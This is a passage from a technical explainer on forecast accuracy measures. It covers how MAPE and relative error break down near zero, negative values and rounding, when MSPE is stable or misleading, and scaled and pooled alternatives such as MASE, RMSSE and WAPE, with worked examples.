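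*Error measures* describes forecasting software that leaves out periods with zero demand. It objects that a production planner cares a great deal whether the forecast was 100 or 1,000 when nothing sold. Leaving these periods out also changes which forecast is best. For example, a spare part might sell 10 units on one day in ten and none on the other nine. Sales are then 10 on every day that is scored, so a constant forecast of 10 has an MRPE of 0%, even though it is ten times average demand. If the analyst keeps the zeros and follows de Myttenaere and colleagues, the best constant forecast is 0, with an MRPE of 100%.

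Undefined values can also cause two models to be scored on different periods. When the actual value is zero, the relative error is 0/0 for a forecast of zero and 2/0 for a forecast of 2. Many programs return "not a number" for the first and infinity for the second, and some averaging functions skip anything that is not a number. A model then gets no credit for the periods in which it correctly forecast zero, while a model that forecast 2 in those periods has an infinite score. If the analyst also removes the infinite values, the periods with an actual value of zero don't count for either model.

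Replacing a zero denominator with a tiny number prevents the division error but leaves the score unstable. With a denominator of 0.000000001, a forecast that is off by 2 has a relative error of 2 billion, so the MRPE depends mostly on how many actual values are zero and which tiny number was chosen. Scores that divide by something other than the actual value avoid this problem.

Hewamalage and colleagues argue that MAPE can't separate good forecasts from bad ones when the actual value is zero, which is true if any nonzero forecast scores infinity. When the actual value is just above zero, better forecasts still score lower. If the actual value is 0.01, a forecast of 0.05 has a relative error of 400%, and a forecast of 5 has one of 49,900%. But even the forecast of 0.05, which missed by 0.04, adds as much to MAPE as a hundred errors of 4% at other points.

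### Negative values and rounding

Series such as profits and temperature changes can cross zero, so some of their values may be close to it. De Myttenaere and colleagues show that for values spread evenly between −1 and 1, every forecast except zero has an infinite expected relative error. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize machine-learning papers that use MAPE on series in this range as if it were a general-purpose measure. Researchers can also turn harmless data into such a series. If they subtract the mean from a year of daily sales before fitting a model, an ordinary day's sales become a number close to zero. Relative error is then unstable when they score the transformed values.

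A forecast of 3 for an actual value of −2 misses by 5, a relative error of 250%. Dividing by −2 instead of 2 gives −250%, which lowers the average. Relative error also pulls forecasts towards zero, which means upwards rather than downwards when the values are negative. If the outcome is equally likely to be −10 or −40, the best forecast under relative error is −10, the higher of the two.

Rounding matters more as values shrink. Suppose a laboratory records concentrations to the nearest 0.01 and a model forecasts 0.05.

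| True value | Relative error with the true value | Recorded value | Relative error with the recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.014 | 257% | 0.01 | 400% |
| 0.006 | 733% | 0.01 | 400% |
| 0.004 | 1,150% | 0.00 | infinite |

Rounding moves each value by less than 0.005, which barely affects the relative error when the actual value is 100 but can change it a lot when the actual value is near zero. A company that reports sales in thousands has the same problem with products that sell little. If actual sales of 1,400 are rounded to 1 thousand, the relative error of a forecast of 2 thousand rises from 43% to 100%. Changing the unit does not affect the MRPE only if the company keeps all the digits.

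### Scales without a true zero

A percentage of a quantity makes sense only if zero means there is none of it. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, list this requirement as a disadvantage of MAPE, though it did not affect their own economic and demographic data, which typically have such a zero. Kolassa gives temperature as an example where percentages make no sense. Zero is the freezing point of water on the Celsius scale and about 18 Celsius degrees colder on the Fahrenheit scale.

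Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit can reverse how relative error ranks two models. Suppose the temperature is 1°C on Monday and −17°C on Tuesday. Model A's forecast is 2°C too high on Monday and exact on Tuesday, while Model B's is exact on Monday and 2°C too high on Tuesday. In Celsius, A's error is 200% of the actual temperature and B's is about 12%, so B ranks higher. In Fahrenheit, the actual temperatures are 33.8°F and 1.4°F, so A's error is about 11% and B's is about 257%, and A ranks higher.

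| | Model A's MRPE | Model B's MRPE |
|---|---|---|
| Celsius | 100% | 5.9% |
| Fahrenheit | 5.3% | 129% |
| Kelvin | 0.36% | 0.39% |

B has a much lower relative error in Celsius because A's miss came on the day closest to 0°C. A has the lower relative error in Fahrenheit because B's miss came on Tuesday, when the temperature was 1.4°F, the closest to zero on that scale. The two models have equal MSPEs on either scale. The kelvin scale has a true zero at the lowest possible temperature, but all weather is so far above it that every forecast has a tiny relative error. A forecast that misses a frost may differ from a correct one by less than 1%.

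### Cases from real data

*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* compares the historical mean, the naive forecast, simple exponential smoothing, and Holt's method, which adds a trend to exponential smoothing, on three real series. MAPE is unsuitable for two of them because monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers are sometimes zero, and monthly returns on Walt Disney shares are sometimes zero or negative.

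Relative error would suit the Disney series poorly even without the exact zeros. If the forecast return is 0.5% and the actual return is 0.1%, the relative error is 400%. For a share that cost $100, the same forecast gives a price of $100.50 when the actual price is $100.10, so the relative error of the price is 0.4%, although the investor's gain or loss is the same whether the error is calculated from returns or prices.

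The third series, N0472 from the M3 forecasting competition, sometimes repeats a value from one period to the next. The naive forecast then has an error of zero, so scores that divide by its error in the same period would require dividing by zero. This can happen even when the values are not small. Hyndman and Koehler stress that none of the three series is unusual. Of the scores they tabulate, only their own, which divides by the naive forecast's average error on past data, works for all three.

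In *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, Davydenko and Fildes (2013) studied 6,882 one-step-ahead monthly forecasts for 412 household and personal-care products. Although these were fast-moving goods, 271 of the actual values were zero, so their percentage errors were undefined. Percentage errors remained a problem even after excluding every actual value below 10, because many of the remaining forecasts missed by more than the actual value.

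For the forecasts that staff adjusted, the software's original figures had a MAPE of 47.9% and the staff's versions had a MAPE of 56.9%, a gap of 9 points. Discarding the most extreme 2% of percentage errors lowered these to 34.5% and 37.2%, a gap of less than 3 points, so most of the staff's apparent disadvantage came from a small fraction of the forecasts. Davydenko and Fildes warn against treating this trimming as a neutral fix. The errors are so skewed that trimming 5% instead of 2% would substantially change the average, and the expected value of a trimmed average depends on how many forecasts went into it.

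The most extreme figure comes from expert judgements, not a time series, though the formula is the same. In *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores*, Nane and Cooke (2023) used 6,761 forecasts by 526 experts, each of whom estimated between 7 and 21 quantities in their own field. They took each expert's median as a point forecast, and the largest MAPE was over one million. Since they do not multiply by 100, that expert's misses averaged more than a million times the true value.

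Nane and Cooke then restricted the analysis to the 326 experts with a MAPE below 2, or 200%, which removed 38% of the experts. The restriction makes a graph readable, but it selects experts by the unstable score. Every expert on a panel answered the same questions, so one tiny true value could remove several members at once, including some who did well on everything else. Among the remaining experts, Nane and Cooke report that MAPE has weak rank correlations, −0.26 and −0.15, with two measures of how well the experts' stated probabilities matched the outcomes. A rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so a MAPE of a million would not have distorted it, and they could have computed it for all 526 experts. Even then, an expert's rank might have depended more on the questions her panel answered than on her skill.

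Small values do not always inflate relative error dramatically. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) describes a model of bicycle rentals in Seoul that missed by 14.6 bicycles on average and had a MAPE of 16.6%, and attributes much of the MAPE to periods of low demand. It also presents a MAPE of 3.5% on power consumption as inflated compared with an average miss of 0.0216, but these two numbers are in different units, so neither is evidence about the other. A MAPE of 3.5% or 16.6% would not alarm most users, and the average alone can't show how much of it comes from periods with small values.

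### Checks on past data

An analyst can check for this problem before choosing a score, using past data and a naive forecast. She should count the zeros and negative values, then compare the smallest actual values with the size of a typical forecast error. If the naive forecast usually misses by 20 units, relative errors of several hundred percent are likely when the series sometimes falls to 5, but unlikely when it has never been below 2,000.

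Next, she can calculate what share of the total relative error comes from the worst 1% of periods. If the errors are roughly normal and the actual values vary little, that share is about 4%. In the uniform example, it is about 60% with 10,000 forecasts and close to 75% with a million. If the share is 30% or more, a handful of periods could determine the result of the comparison. With fewer than 100 forecasts, she can use the share from the single worst period instead.

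Two counts give a rough estimate of the power a. If 40 past values are below 10 and 20 of them are below 5, halving the threshold halves the count, which suggests that a is 1 and the relative error has an infinite mean. If only 10 are below 5, the count falls to a quarter, which suggests that a is 2 and the relative error has a finite mean but an infinite variance. A steeper fall is better because it suggests that the variance is also finite. The estimate is crude with so few values, so it is worth repeating with other thresholds. If the series takes negative values, the counts should use distances from zero.

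Another simple check is to plot the running MRPE after each forecast. A stable score fluctuates at first and then levels off, while an unstable one drifts down for long stretches and jumps whenever a very small actual value occurs. The analyst can also remove the period with the smallest actual value and see whether a different model then scores better. This is a test of the score, so she should not report the trimmed result as the original.

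Relative error may look stable on past data only because the smallest values have not come up yet. If a series has no trend or seasonality and its values are equally likely to come in any order, the chance that the test period contains a new minimum equals the test period's share of all the data. With 100 months of past data and a 20-month test period, that chance is 20/120, or one in six.

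## Where squared error works and where it misleads

Squared error involves no division, so it works for actual values that are zero, negative or close to zero. A forecast of 3 for an actual value of −2 has a squared error of 25, and so does a forecast of 105 for an actual value of 100. As Gneiting notes, squared error depends only on the difference between the forecast and the actual value, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. Subtracting the mean from a series, which can make relative error useless, therefore doesn't change the MSPE. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every squared error by 1.8², or 3.24, so the ranking of the models stays the same.

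In *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting*, Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues (2013) tested several scores on simulated demand for spare parts. In one simulation, a part sold in about 20% of 100,000 periods, almost always one unit at a time. They compared exponential smoothing, a constant forecast of zero, and a version of Croston's method, which separately smooths the sizes of sales and the gaps between them. They assumed that a good score must rank Croston's method first and the zero forecast last, because stock managers have relied on Croston's method for decades and a forecast of zero is useless to them.

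MSPE gave this order, scoring Croston's method at 0.163, exponential smoothing at 0.169 and a forecast of zero at 0.202. Average absolute error ranked the zero forecast first, because the median of such demand is zero. Relative error, which they calculated only for periods with sales, ranked exponential smoothing slightly ahead of Croston's method. MSPE was the only existing score that gave the expected order in all four simulations of this kind.

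The three MSPEs are close together because most of the error comes from variation in demand that no forecast can predict. A part that sells one unit in 20% of periods has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is nearly all of Croston's 0.163. Prestwich and colleagues also measured the forecasts against the true mean of the simulated demand. The average squared error was then 0.0017 for Croston's method and 0.0086 for exponential smoothing, about five times as large. The true mean of real sales is unknown, so an analyst sees only 0.163 and 0.169 and could easily dismiss the difference.

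In further simulations, where sales came in streaks, MSPE did not always rank the methods in the expected order, and Prestwich and colleagues call it unreliable for that reason. But the expected order may be wrong. During a streak, the last few periods are a good guide to the next one. Exponential smoothing updates its forecast every period, while Croston's method updates only when something sells, so exponential smoothing may be the better one-step-ahead forecast in these simulations.

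### Splitting MSPE into bias and variance

MSPE also shows how much of a model's error comes from forecasting consistently too high or too low. Write each error as the average error plus a deviation from it. Squaring and averaging, as in the earlier split of expected squared error, gives

MSPE = (average error)² + variance of the errors

In the four-period example, model A's errors (forecast minus actual value) were −4, 3, 2 and 3, and model B's were −12, −8, −3 and 0.5.

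| | Average error | Squared bias | Variance of errors | MSPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Model B | −5.6 | 31.6 | 22.7 | 54.3 |

More than half of B's MSPE comes from bias. Adding 5.6 to each of its forecasts would cut its MSPE to 22.7, which is still higher than A's. An analyst making this correction should estimate its size from earlier forecasts, not from the test data.

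The split can miss a bias that changes sign. If a model is 5 too high in every winter month and 5 too low in every summer month, its average error over the year is zero, and its whole MSPE of 25 counts as variance, even though a simple seasonal correction would remove it. Calculating the split separately for each season reveals the bias.

### Averaging over series in different units

Suppose a wholesaler forecasts sales of flour and salt in kilograms. Model A misses flour by 10 kg and salt by 1 kg, and model B misses flour by 8 kg and salt by 4 kg. The average squared error is 50.5 for A and 40 for B, so B scores better. If the wholesaler records salt in grams instead, the misses on salt become 1,000 and 4,000. The averages are then about 500,000 for A and 8 million for B, so A scores far better, and the flour errors hardly affect the result. Changing a series from kilograms to grams multiplies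 its average squared error by a million. Taking the square root for each series before averaging reduces the factor to a thousand, which is still enough to decide most comparisons.

This happened in the M-Competition, a contest described in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982). Experts used 24 methods to forecast up to 1,001 series, which ranged from single companies' figures to national output. The organisers reported mean squared error as one of five measures. They left out a few series with a MAPE above 1,000%, but that did not limit the influence of series with large units.

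The economist Arnold Zellner later argued that a Bayesian method had been the most accurate because it had the lowest root mean squared error. Chris Chatfield re-examined the data in 1988 and, according to *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, found that five of the 1,001 series largely determined the ranking by root mean squared error. *Forecasting and loss functions* (1988) also concluded separately that methods did well on mean squared error in the competition only because they did well on a small number of large-scale series. The Bayesian method may have forecast those few series well, but that is very weak evidence of how well it forecast the rest.

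In a commentary published with Armstrong and Collopy's *Generalization and Communication Issues in the Use of Error Measures* (1992), Chatfield calls it "perfectly reasonable" to compare models of a single series by mean squared error. But he calls averaging the raw figures across series "disastrous", and he advises readers to disregard the competition's results on that measure.

### Series whose errors grow with their level

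A milder form of the same problem can arise within one series. Suppose a toy shop sells about 100 units a week for 48 weeks and 1,000 a week in the four weeks before Christmas, and a model's typical error is 5% of sales throughout. The error is 5 units in an ordinary week and 50 in a Christmas week, so a tenfold difference in sales becomes a hundredfold difference in squared error, from 25 to 2,500. The four Christmas weeks contribute 10,000 to the year's total squared error and the other 48 contribute 1,200, so 8% of the weeks account for 89% of the MSPE.

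A second model has typical errors of 10% in ordinary weeks and 4% before Christmas. Its total is 48 × 100 + 4 × 1,600 = 11,200, the same as the first model's. Under MSPE, cutting the error from 5% to 4% in the four weeks before Christmas offsets doubling it in the other 48.

The shopkeeper may well care more about December. But if every unit of error costs her the same, an error ten times as large in a Christmas week should count ten times as much, and squared error counts it a hundred times as much. Relative error then gives the Christmas week too little weight, because it treats a 5% miss the same whether it is 5 toys or 50.

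### How large errors make MSPE unstable

Relative error can become unstable when actual values are small, and MSPE can become unstable when some errors are large. If 50 forecasts have a typical error of 1 and one misses by 10, that miss adds 100/50 = 2 to an MSPE that would otherwise be about 1. The same miss raises the average absolute error by about a quarter.

The standard error of an MSPE measures how far it typically falls from the value it would reach with unlimited forecasts. Suppose the n errors, e, are independent and average zero, with variance σ². The variance of e² is E(e⁴) − σ⁴. Dividing E(e⁴) by σ⁴ gives the kurtosis, K, which is higher when extreme errors are more common. As a fraction of the MSPE's long-run value σ², the standard error is then

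√((K − 1)/n)

Normal errors have a kurtosis of 3, so with 50 forecasts the standard error is √(2/50), or 20%. Student's t distribution resembles the normal but produces more extreme values, especially when it has few degrees of freedom. Its kurtosis is 3 + 6/(d − 4) for d degrees of freedom above 4.

| Distribution of errors | Kurtosis | Standard error of MSPE with 50 forecasts | Forecasts needed for a standard error of 10% |
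|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 | 20% | 200 |
| Student t, 10 degrees of freedom | 4 | 24% | 300 |
| Student t, 6 degrees | 6 | 32% | 500 |
| Student t, 5 degrees | 9 | 40% | 800 |
| Student t, 4 degrees or fewer | infinite | infinite | no number is enough |

With 3 or 4 degrees of freedom, the MSPE eventually settles, though with sudden jumps. With 2 or fewer, even the expected squared error is infinite.

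These figures assume that the errors have the same spread in every period. The toy shop's errors vary in spread, and four weeks account for most of the total squared error, so the 52 forecasts estimate the MSPE only about as precisely as five forecasts with equal spread would. Even if the errors in each week are normal, the standard error of the year's MSPE is 63%. Clusters of bad periods, which occur in financial markets, also make an MSPE less certain than the table indicates.

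Under squared error, one shock can decide a comparison even if neither model predicted it. Suppose two models forecast 100 and 102, and a surprise order pushes the actual value to 200. The squared errors are 10,000 and 9,604, so the second model's is lower by 396. If the actual value is 95 in a more ordinary period, the same forecasts have squared errors of 25 and 49, so the first model's is lower by 24. The first model would need 17 such periods to make up for the shock.

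A huge squared error always comes from a miss that was large in the units of the series, whereas a huge relative error can come from a small one. Anyone who investigates a huge squared error will therefore at least find something that went wrong.

### Armstrong and Collopy's comparison of error measures

The best-known evidence against root mean squared error comes from *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, in which Armstrong and Collopy compared six measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-Competition. Three were root mean squared error, MAPE and the median absolute percentage error. The other three compare a method with the naive forecast. "Percent better" is the share of series on which the method has the smaller error. The remaining two divide the method's error on each series by the naive forecast's, then take the geometric mean or the median of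 these ratios.

To test reliability, they divided the annual series into five groups of 18 and the quarterly series into five groups of 20 or 21. With each measure, they ranked 11 forecasting methods on every annual group and 13 on every quarterly group. A reliable measure should give a similar ranking in every group. They calculated the rank correlation between the rankings from each pair of groups, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and averaged the results. They did this for forecasts one quarter, eight quarters, one year and six years ahead.

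To test validity, they averaged the six measures' rankings into a consensus ranking and checked how closely each measure agreed with it on the full set of series. They used their own judgement to rate each measure's protection against outliers, sensitivity to small changes in a model, and relevance to decisions.

| Measure | Reliability, one quarter ahead | Reliability, one year ahead | Reliability, average of four tests | Average correlation with consensus | Protection against outliers | Relevance to decisions |
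|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.62 | Poor | Good |
| MAPE | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Poor | Fair |
| Median absolute percentage error | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.89 | Good | Fair |
| Geometric mean error ratio | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.89 | Fair | Poor |
| Median error ratio | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.88 | Good | Poor |
| Percent better | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.69 | Good | Poor |

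Root mean squared error was the least reliable measure on average. For forecasts eight quarters ahead, its reliability was −0.13, so a method's rank on one group of series was no help in predicting its rank on another. Armstrong and Collopy advise against using it to compare methods across series because it is unreliable and sensitive to outliers.

Armstrong and Collopy also estimate that root mean squared error would need 170 annual series to match the statistical significance that percent better reaches with 18, while MAPE would need 49. The estimates of 170 and 49 are doubtful because the formula behind them requires the number of methods ranked, which was 11, and Armstrong and Collopy used the number of series instead. The reliability figures in the table do not depend on this calculation.

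In the commentary published with Armstrong and Collopy's reply, the demographer Dennis Ahlburg raises a different objection to the validity test, pointing out that judging by consensus counts against any measure with a different focus. Root mean squared error is the only one of the six that squares errors, so we should expect it to disagree somewhat with the others. Much of the disagreement was noise, however. The correlation between the one-year-ahead rankings by root mean squared error and by median error ratio rose from −0.31 with 18 annual series to 0.79 with all 90. Root mean squared error's agreement with MAPE improved much less, from 0.44 to 0.51.

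More seriously, the study cannot separate the effect of squaring from the effect of units, because root mean squared error was the only one of the six measures that squares errors and also the only one that depends on the unit. Armstrong and Collopy mention but did not test root mean square percentage error, which squares errors without depending on the unit. They also did not test the average absolute error in raw units. Their results are therefore good evidence against pooling raw errors from different series, a problem already visible in Chatfield's five series, but much weaker evidence against squaring.

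Later advice sometimes drops this distinction. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (2012) includes "do not use Mean Square Error" in a checklist of 32 principles. But Armstrong and Collopy cautioned that their conclusions do not necessarily apply to a single series, where the choice of measure should depend on the decision the forecast serves. *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a survey of the major measures, even prefers mean squared error, along with a modified MAPE, for reporting the results of one specific method.

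The study also does not show that analysts should stop fitting models by squared error, because Armstrong and Collopy did not discuss fitting, as *Rule based forecasting* notes. Zellner had argued that models should be fitted and evaluated with the same measure. *Forecasting and loss functions* replies that one forecast often has too many uses for this to be practical, and that there was little evidence it would change how methods compare. It is more likely to change the comparison for skewed series, where the two scores have very different targets.

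### When large errors are costly

Some users want large errors to dominate the score. Armstrong and Collopy give the examples of floods and droughts, electricity shortages, and cash flow at a company short of money, and concede that root mean squared error might suit such cases if the series have comparable scales. In a comment on their study, Stephen Taylor, a finance researcher, writes that market prices occasionally move dramatically, with real consequences. Researchers in his field, he says, would therefore consider it dubious to trim these moves from an evaluation.

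Squared error is appropriate when each additional unit of error does more harm than the one before. Suppose a grid operator who has forecast too little demand buys reserve power, and the first 10 megawatts cost $10 each, the next 10 cost $20 each, and so on. A shortfall of 20 megawatts costs $300 and one of 40 costs $1,000. Doubling the error more than triples the cost, which is closer to the fourfold increase in squared error than to the twofold increase in absolute error. The argument is weaker if surpluses and shortfalls cost different amounts, because squared error scores a surplus of 40 megawatts the same as a shortfall of 40.

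Heavy tails are a problem for users who care most about large errors, because those same errors make the MSPE uncertain. Trimming them would stabilise the score but discard what it is supposed to measure. These users need a longer test period instead, and with few data they may have to accept that they can't tell which model is better.

### When MSPE is the safer choice

For a single series, MSPE is safer than MRPE if some actual values are zero, negative or small compared with the typical forecast error. It is also safer if the user needs forecasts of the mean, for example because the forecasts must add up to a total. In both cases, the errors should be of similar size at high and low levels of the series, or the user should want the high levels to dominate the score.

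An analyst can check whether a few periods will dominate the squared error by running a naive forecast on past data. She first compares the typical error in the third of periods with the highest actual values to that in the lowest third. If it is three times as large, the high periods will carry nine times the weight. She should also check what share of the total squared error comes from the single largest miss. With 50 normally distributed errors, that share is usually about an eighth. A share of a third or more suggests that 50 forecasts are too few for a trustworthy MSPE.

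Across several series, MSPE is safer only if the series share a unit and have errors of similar size, such as temperatures at neighbouring weather stations. If the series differ in scale and every actual value is far from zero, MRPE is safer. A retailer with thousands of products, some selling by the pallet and others once a month, can't rely on either score and needs one that divides by something other than the actual value, such as scaled squared error.

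## Scores that avoid dividing by small actual values

Most replacements for relative error still divide by some quantity, and they fail when that quantity is small. In the example below, a shop sold 6, 10, 8, 12 and 6 units of a product over five weeks. Two models then forecast the next four weeks, one week ahead each time.

| Week | Actual value | A's forecast | B's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 7 |
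| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 | 6 |

Relative error can't compare these models, because in week 3 it is infinite for A and 0/0 for B.

### Dropping, flooring and taking medians

The simplest fix is to average the relative error only over periods whose actual value is at least some cut-off c. Without week 3, A has an MRPE of 18% and B has 31%. But actual values just above the cut-off still produce large relative errors.

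Dropping periods also changes the target, as leaving out the zeros did for the spare part. Only outcomes above the cut-off affect the best forecast, by Gneiting's theorem on weighted scores. If the analyst drops values below 15, the shopkeeper who expects sales of 10, 20 or 60 should forecast 20 instead of 10.

Another repair keeps every period but puts a floor under the denominator:

|y − x| / max(|y|, c)

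With a floor of c under the denominator, a forecast of x for an actual value of zero has a finite error of x/c. Which forecast scores better can depend on the floor the analyst chooses. With a floor of 1, A's error averages 64% and B's 23%, so B does better, but A does better with any floor above about 5.3.

The floor moves the best forecast from the relative-error target towards the median. For the shopkeeper, any floor above 12 raises the best forecast from 10 to 20. Adding a constant to the denominator has a similar effect. The floor and the added constant are both in the units of the series, and Hewamalage and colleagues point out that a threshold of 0.5 can't suit both a series that reaches 1,000 and one that stays between 0 and 1.

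A third repair takes the median of the relative errors instead of their mean. A's infinite error in week 3 then counts only as the largest of four, and A's median is 21% against B's 25%. Small actual values can't dominate the result unless they affect about half the periods. But a model's largest errors could double without changing its score. The median also has no target in the sense used so far, because it is not an average of scores from single periods.

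In the consumer-goods data that Davydenko and Fildes studied, staff adjustments lowered the median relative error from 25.0% to 20.0% but raised the mean, even after trimming. The adjustments improved the typical forecast but made some of the bad ones worse in percentage terms.

### Symmetric MAPE

Symmetric MAPE divides each error by the average of the actual value and the forecast:

symmetric MAPE = 100 × (1/n) Σ 2|yₜ − xₜ| / (|yₜ| + |xₜ|)

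Dividing the absolute error by the average of the forecast and the actual value gives a score that stays the same when the two are swapped. A forecast of 150 for an actual value of 100 scores 40%, and so does a forecast of 100 for an actual value of 150. The relative errors are 50% and 33%, respectively.

The score is not symmetric in the more useful sense, because it penalizes a forecast below the actual value more than one equally far above it. Hyndsight's *Errors on percentage errors* uses an actual value of 100 and forecasts of 90 and 110. Both have a relative error of 10%, but their symmetric errors are 10.5% and 9.5%. The score does penalize forecasts equally when they are too low or too high by the same factor, so forecasts of half and double the actual value both score 67%.

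Gneiting's theorem does not give the target, because the denominator contains the forecast. Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you're precise?* calls the score's target "a complete mystery", but some cases are easy to work out. The score depends only on the ratio of forecast to actual value, and it rises as the logarithm of that ratio moves away from zero in either direction. If the outcome is lognormal, Granger's result for symmetric distributions applies on the log scale, and the best forecast is the median. The shopkeeper's best forecast is also the median, 20, but no such simple rule holds for every distribution.

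When the actual value is zero, every nonzero forecast scores 200% on symmetric MAPE. If the analyst counts 0/0 as zero, A averages 63% and B averages 26%. If B had forecast 0.1 in week 3 instead of 0, its average would have been 76%, which is worse than A's. A forecast of 1,000 that week would have given B the same 76%. If more than half the actual values are zero, a constant forecast of zero scores below 100% and any positive constant scores above 100%.

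With symmetric MAPE, no single period among 50 forecasts can add more than 4 percentage points to the average. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error*, say the score resists outliers for this reason. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, therefore go slightly too far when they say that symmetric MAPE solves none of MAPE's problems. But the limit on each period also means that the score barely changes as a large overestimate grows. For an actual value of 10, forecasts of 1,000 and 10,000 score 196% and 199.6%.

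Published figures may also use different formulas. Some versions omit the absolute value signs in the denominator, so the score can be negative, or infinite when the forecast and the actual value sum to zero. The M3 competition's data were all positive, but some of its forecasts were negative, so the choice of formula mattered there. Rob Hyndman, who wrote the Hyndsight post, could not reproduce the competition's published results with any of the definitions.

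### Pooling the errors

Pooled percentage error adds up the errors and the actual values before dividing:

pooled percentage error = 100 × Σ|yₜ − xₜ| / Σ|yₜ|

It is also called weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) or the MAD/mean ratio. The shop sold 24 units in the four weeks. A missed by a total of 6 units and B by 8, so their pooled errors are 25% and 33%. Week 3 adds A's miss of 2 units to the numerator and nothing to the denominator. If B had forecast 0.1 units that week, its score would have risen by less than half a percentage point.

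The score becomes infinite or undefined only if every actual value in the test period is zero, which can happen with a slow-selling product and a short test. When two models are scored on the same test data, the denominator is the same for both, so the one with the smaller total absolute error always gets the better score.

The pooled error's target is close to the median when the test has many periods, because no single actual value affects the denominator much. With only one period, the pooled error is the same as the relative error. A retailer who calculates the pooled error for each product over two or three periods and then averages over products therefore brings back some of the bias towards low forecasts. The average can also depend on a few products that sold very little.

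Pooling across all products avoids those small denominators, but the result still depends on the units. If the wholesaler records salt in grams, flour again hardly affects the result. Even with a common unit, the products that sell most largely determine it. A warehouse manager may want this, but the result then hardly measures forecast accuracy for the other products.

Dividing each series' errors by the average of its past values avoids the pull towards low forecasts. The forecast that minimizes the expected score is exactly the median if absolute errors are divided by the average, and exactly the mean if squared errors are divided by the squared average. The average must still be close to the current level of the series. If a product's sales have grown tenfold since the past data were collected, the denominator is too small and the product counts too heavily in the overall score.

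### Scaled errors

A scaled error divides by how much the series used to move, not by how high it was. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* introduced the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE:

MASE = average |yₜ − xₜ| in the test period / average |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| in the past data

The denominator is the naive forecast's average error on past data. For seasonal series, analysts often use a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. The squared version is the root mean squared scaled error, or RMSSE, which the M5 forecasting competition used:

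RMSSE = √[average (yₜ − xₜ)² in the test period / average (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² in the past data]

The shop's past sales changed by 4, 2, 4 and 6 units from week to week, an average of 4, and the squares of these changes average 18. A's average miss is 1.5 and B's is 2, so dividing by 4 gives MASEs of 0.38 and 0.50. Their MSPEs are 2.5 and 7.5, and dividing by 18 and taking square roots gives RMSSEs of 0.37 and 0.65. The zero in week 3 causes no problem, and negative values wouldn't either.

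On one series, MASE divides every model's mean absolute error by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change and the target is still the median. MASE is useful for combining series in different units, because converting salt from kilograms to grams multiplies both the errors and the denominator by a thousand, which leaves the score unchanged.

RMSSE targets the mean only if each series has enough forecasts. With a single forecast per series, the square root undoes the squaring, so RMSSE is the absolute error divided by a constant and targets the median. An analyst with many series and few forecasts of each should average the scaled squared errors over all the series before taking any square root.

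MASE and RMSSE fail when the past data hardly vary. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared 13 forecasting methods on data published after the release of every pretrained model they tested. One of their 47 electricity series recorded hydropower in a Danish price area that has none, so it was almost constant at zero. Dividing by its tiny past naive error raised two neural models' mean MASE across the whole group to about a million, so their MASE on that series must have been around 47 million.

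These forecasts ran 48 hours ahead, but the same division would cause the same problem one step ahead. Moghadasi and Ghaderi removed the series under a rule that excludes any series whose input data has fewer than three distinct values. The rule is easy to state in advance, but a series that is zero apart from two different tiny values would pass it. An analyst should therefore also list the smallest denominators before calculating any scores.

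For their main comparison, they ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks. Their conclusion for the electricity group was the same with and without the hydropower series, since no method can rank below 13th on it. The drawback of ranks is that a method that is slightly better on most series and far worse on one can still come first.

A scaled error can also mislead after a sudden change in level or volatility. If a product's sales were steady for years and then became erratic, every model will have a large MASE. Hewamalage and colleagues show a model that beats the seasonal naive forecast in the test period despite having a MASE above 1. Calculating the naive forecast's score in the test period avoids this misreading.

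### When most values are zero

Scaling does not help if absolute error is the wrong measure. When more than half the possible values are zero, pooled error and MASE favor a forecast of zero, as absolute error did for the spare parts. In Modern Forecasting's simulation of a series with about 60% zeros, a forecast of zero has an average absolute error of 12.4, compared with 15.4 for a forecast equal to the average of past values.

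When exactly half of the actual values are zero, absolute error may not separate the forecasts. If a part sells one unit in half of all periods and none in the others, every constant forecast from 0 to 1 has an expected absolute error of 0.5. In a simulation very close to this example, Prestwich and colleagues found average absolute errors of 0.4995 for exponential smoothing and 0.4996 for both Croston's method and a forecast of zero. Squared error separated the three clearly, at 0.263, 0.256 and 0.500 respectively.

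### Geometric means of error ratios

Another way to remove the unit is to divide one model's error by another's on the same periods. For each series i, let rᵢ be the model's mean absolute error (MAE) divided by a benchmark's, and let nᵢ be the number of forecasts. Davydenko and Fildes recommend averaging the logarithms of these ratios and converting back:

average relative MAE = exp(Σ nᵢ log rᵢ / Σ nᵢ)

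A result of 0.90 means that the model's errors are 10% smaller than the benchmark's on average, using the geometric mean. If a model halves the benchmark's error on one series and doubles it on another, the geometric mean of ½ and 2 is 1, a tie. The ordinary mean is 1.25, which makes the model look worse than the benchmark. But dividing the benchmark's errors by the model's also gives an ordinary mean of 1.25, which makes the benchmark look worse. The ranking of models by geometric mean does not depend on the benchmark, because changing the benchmark multiplies every model's result by the same number.

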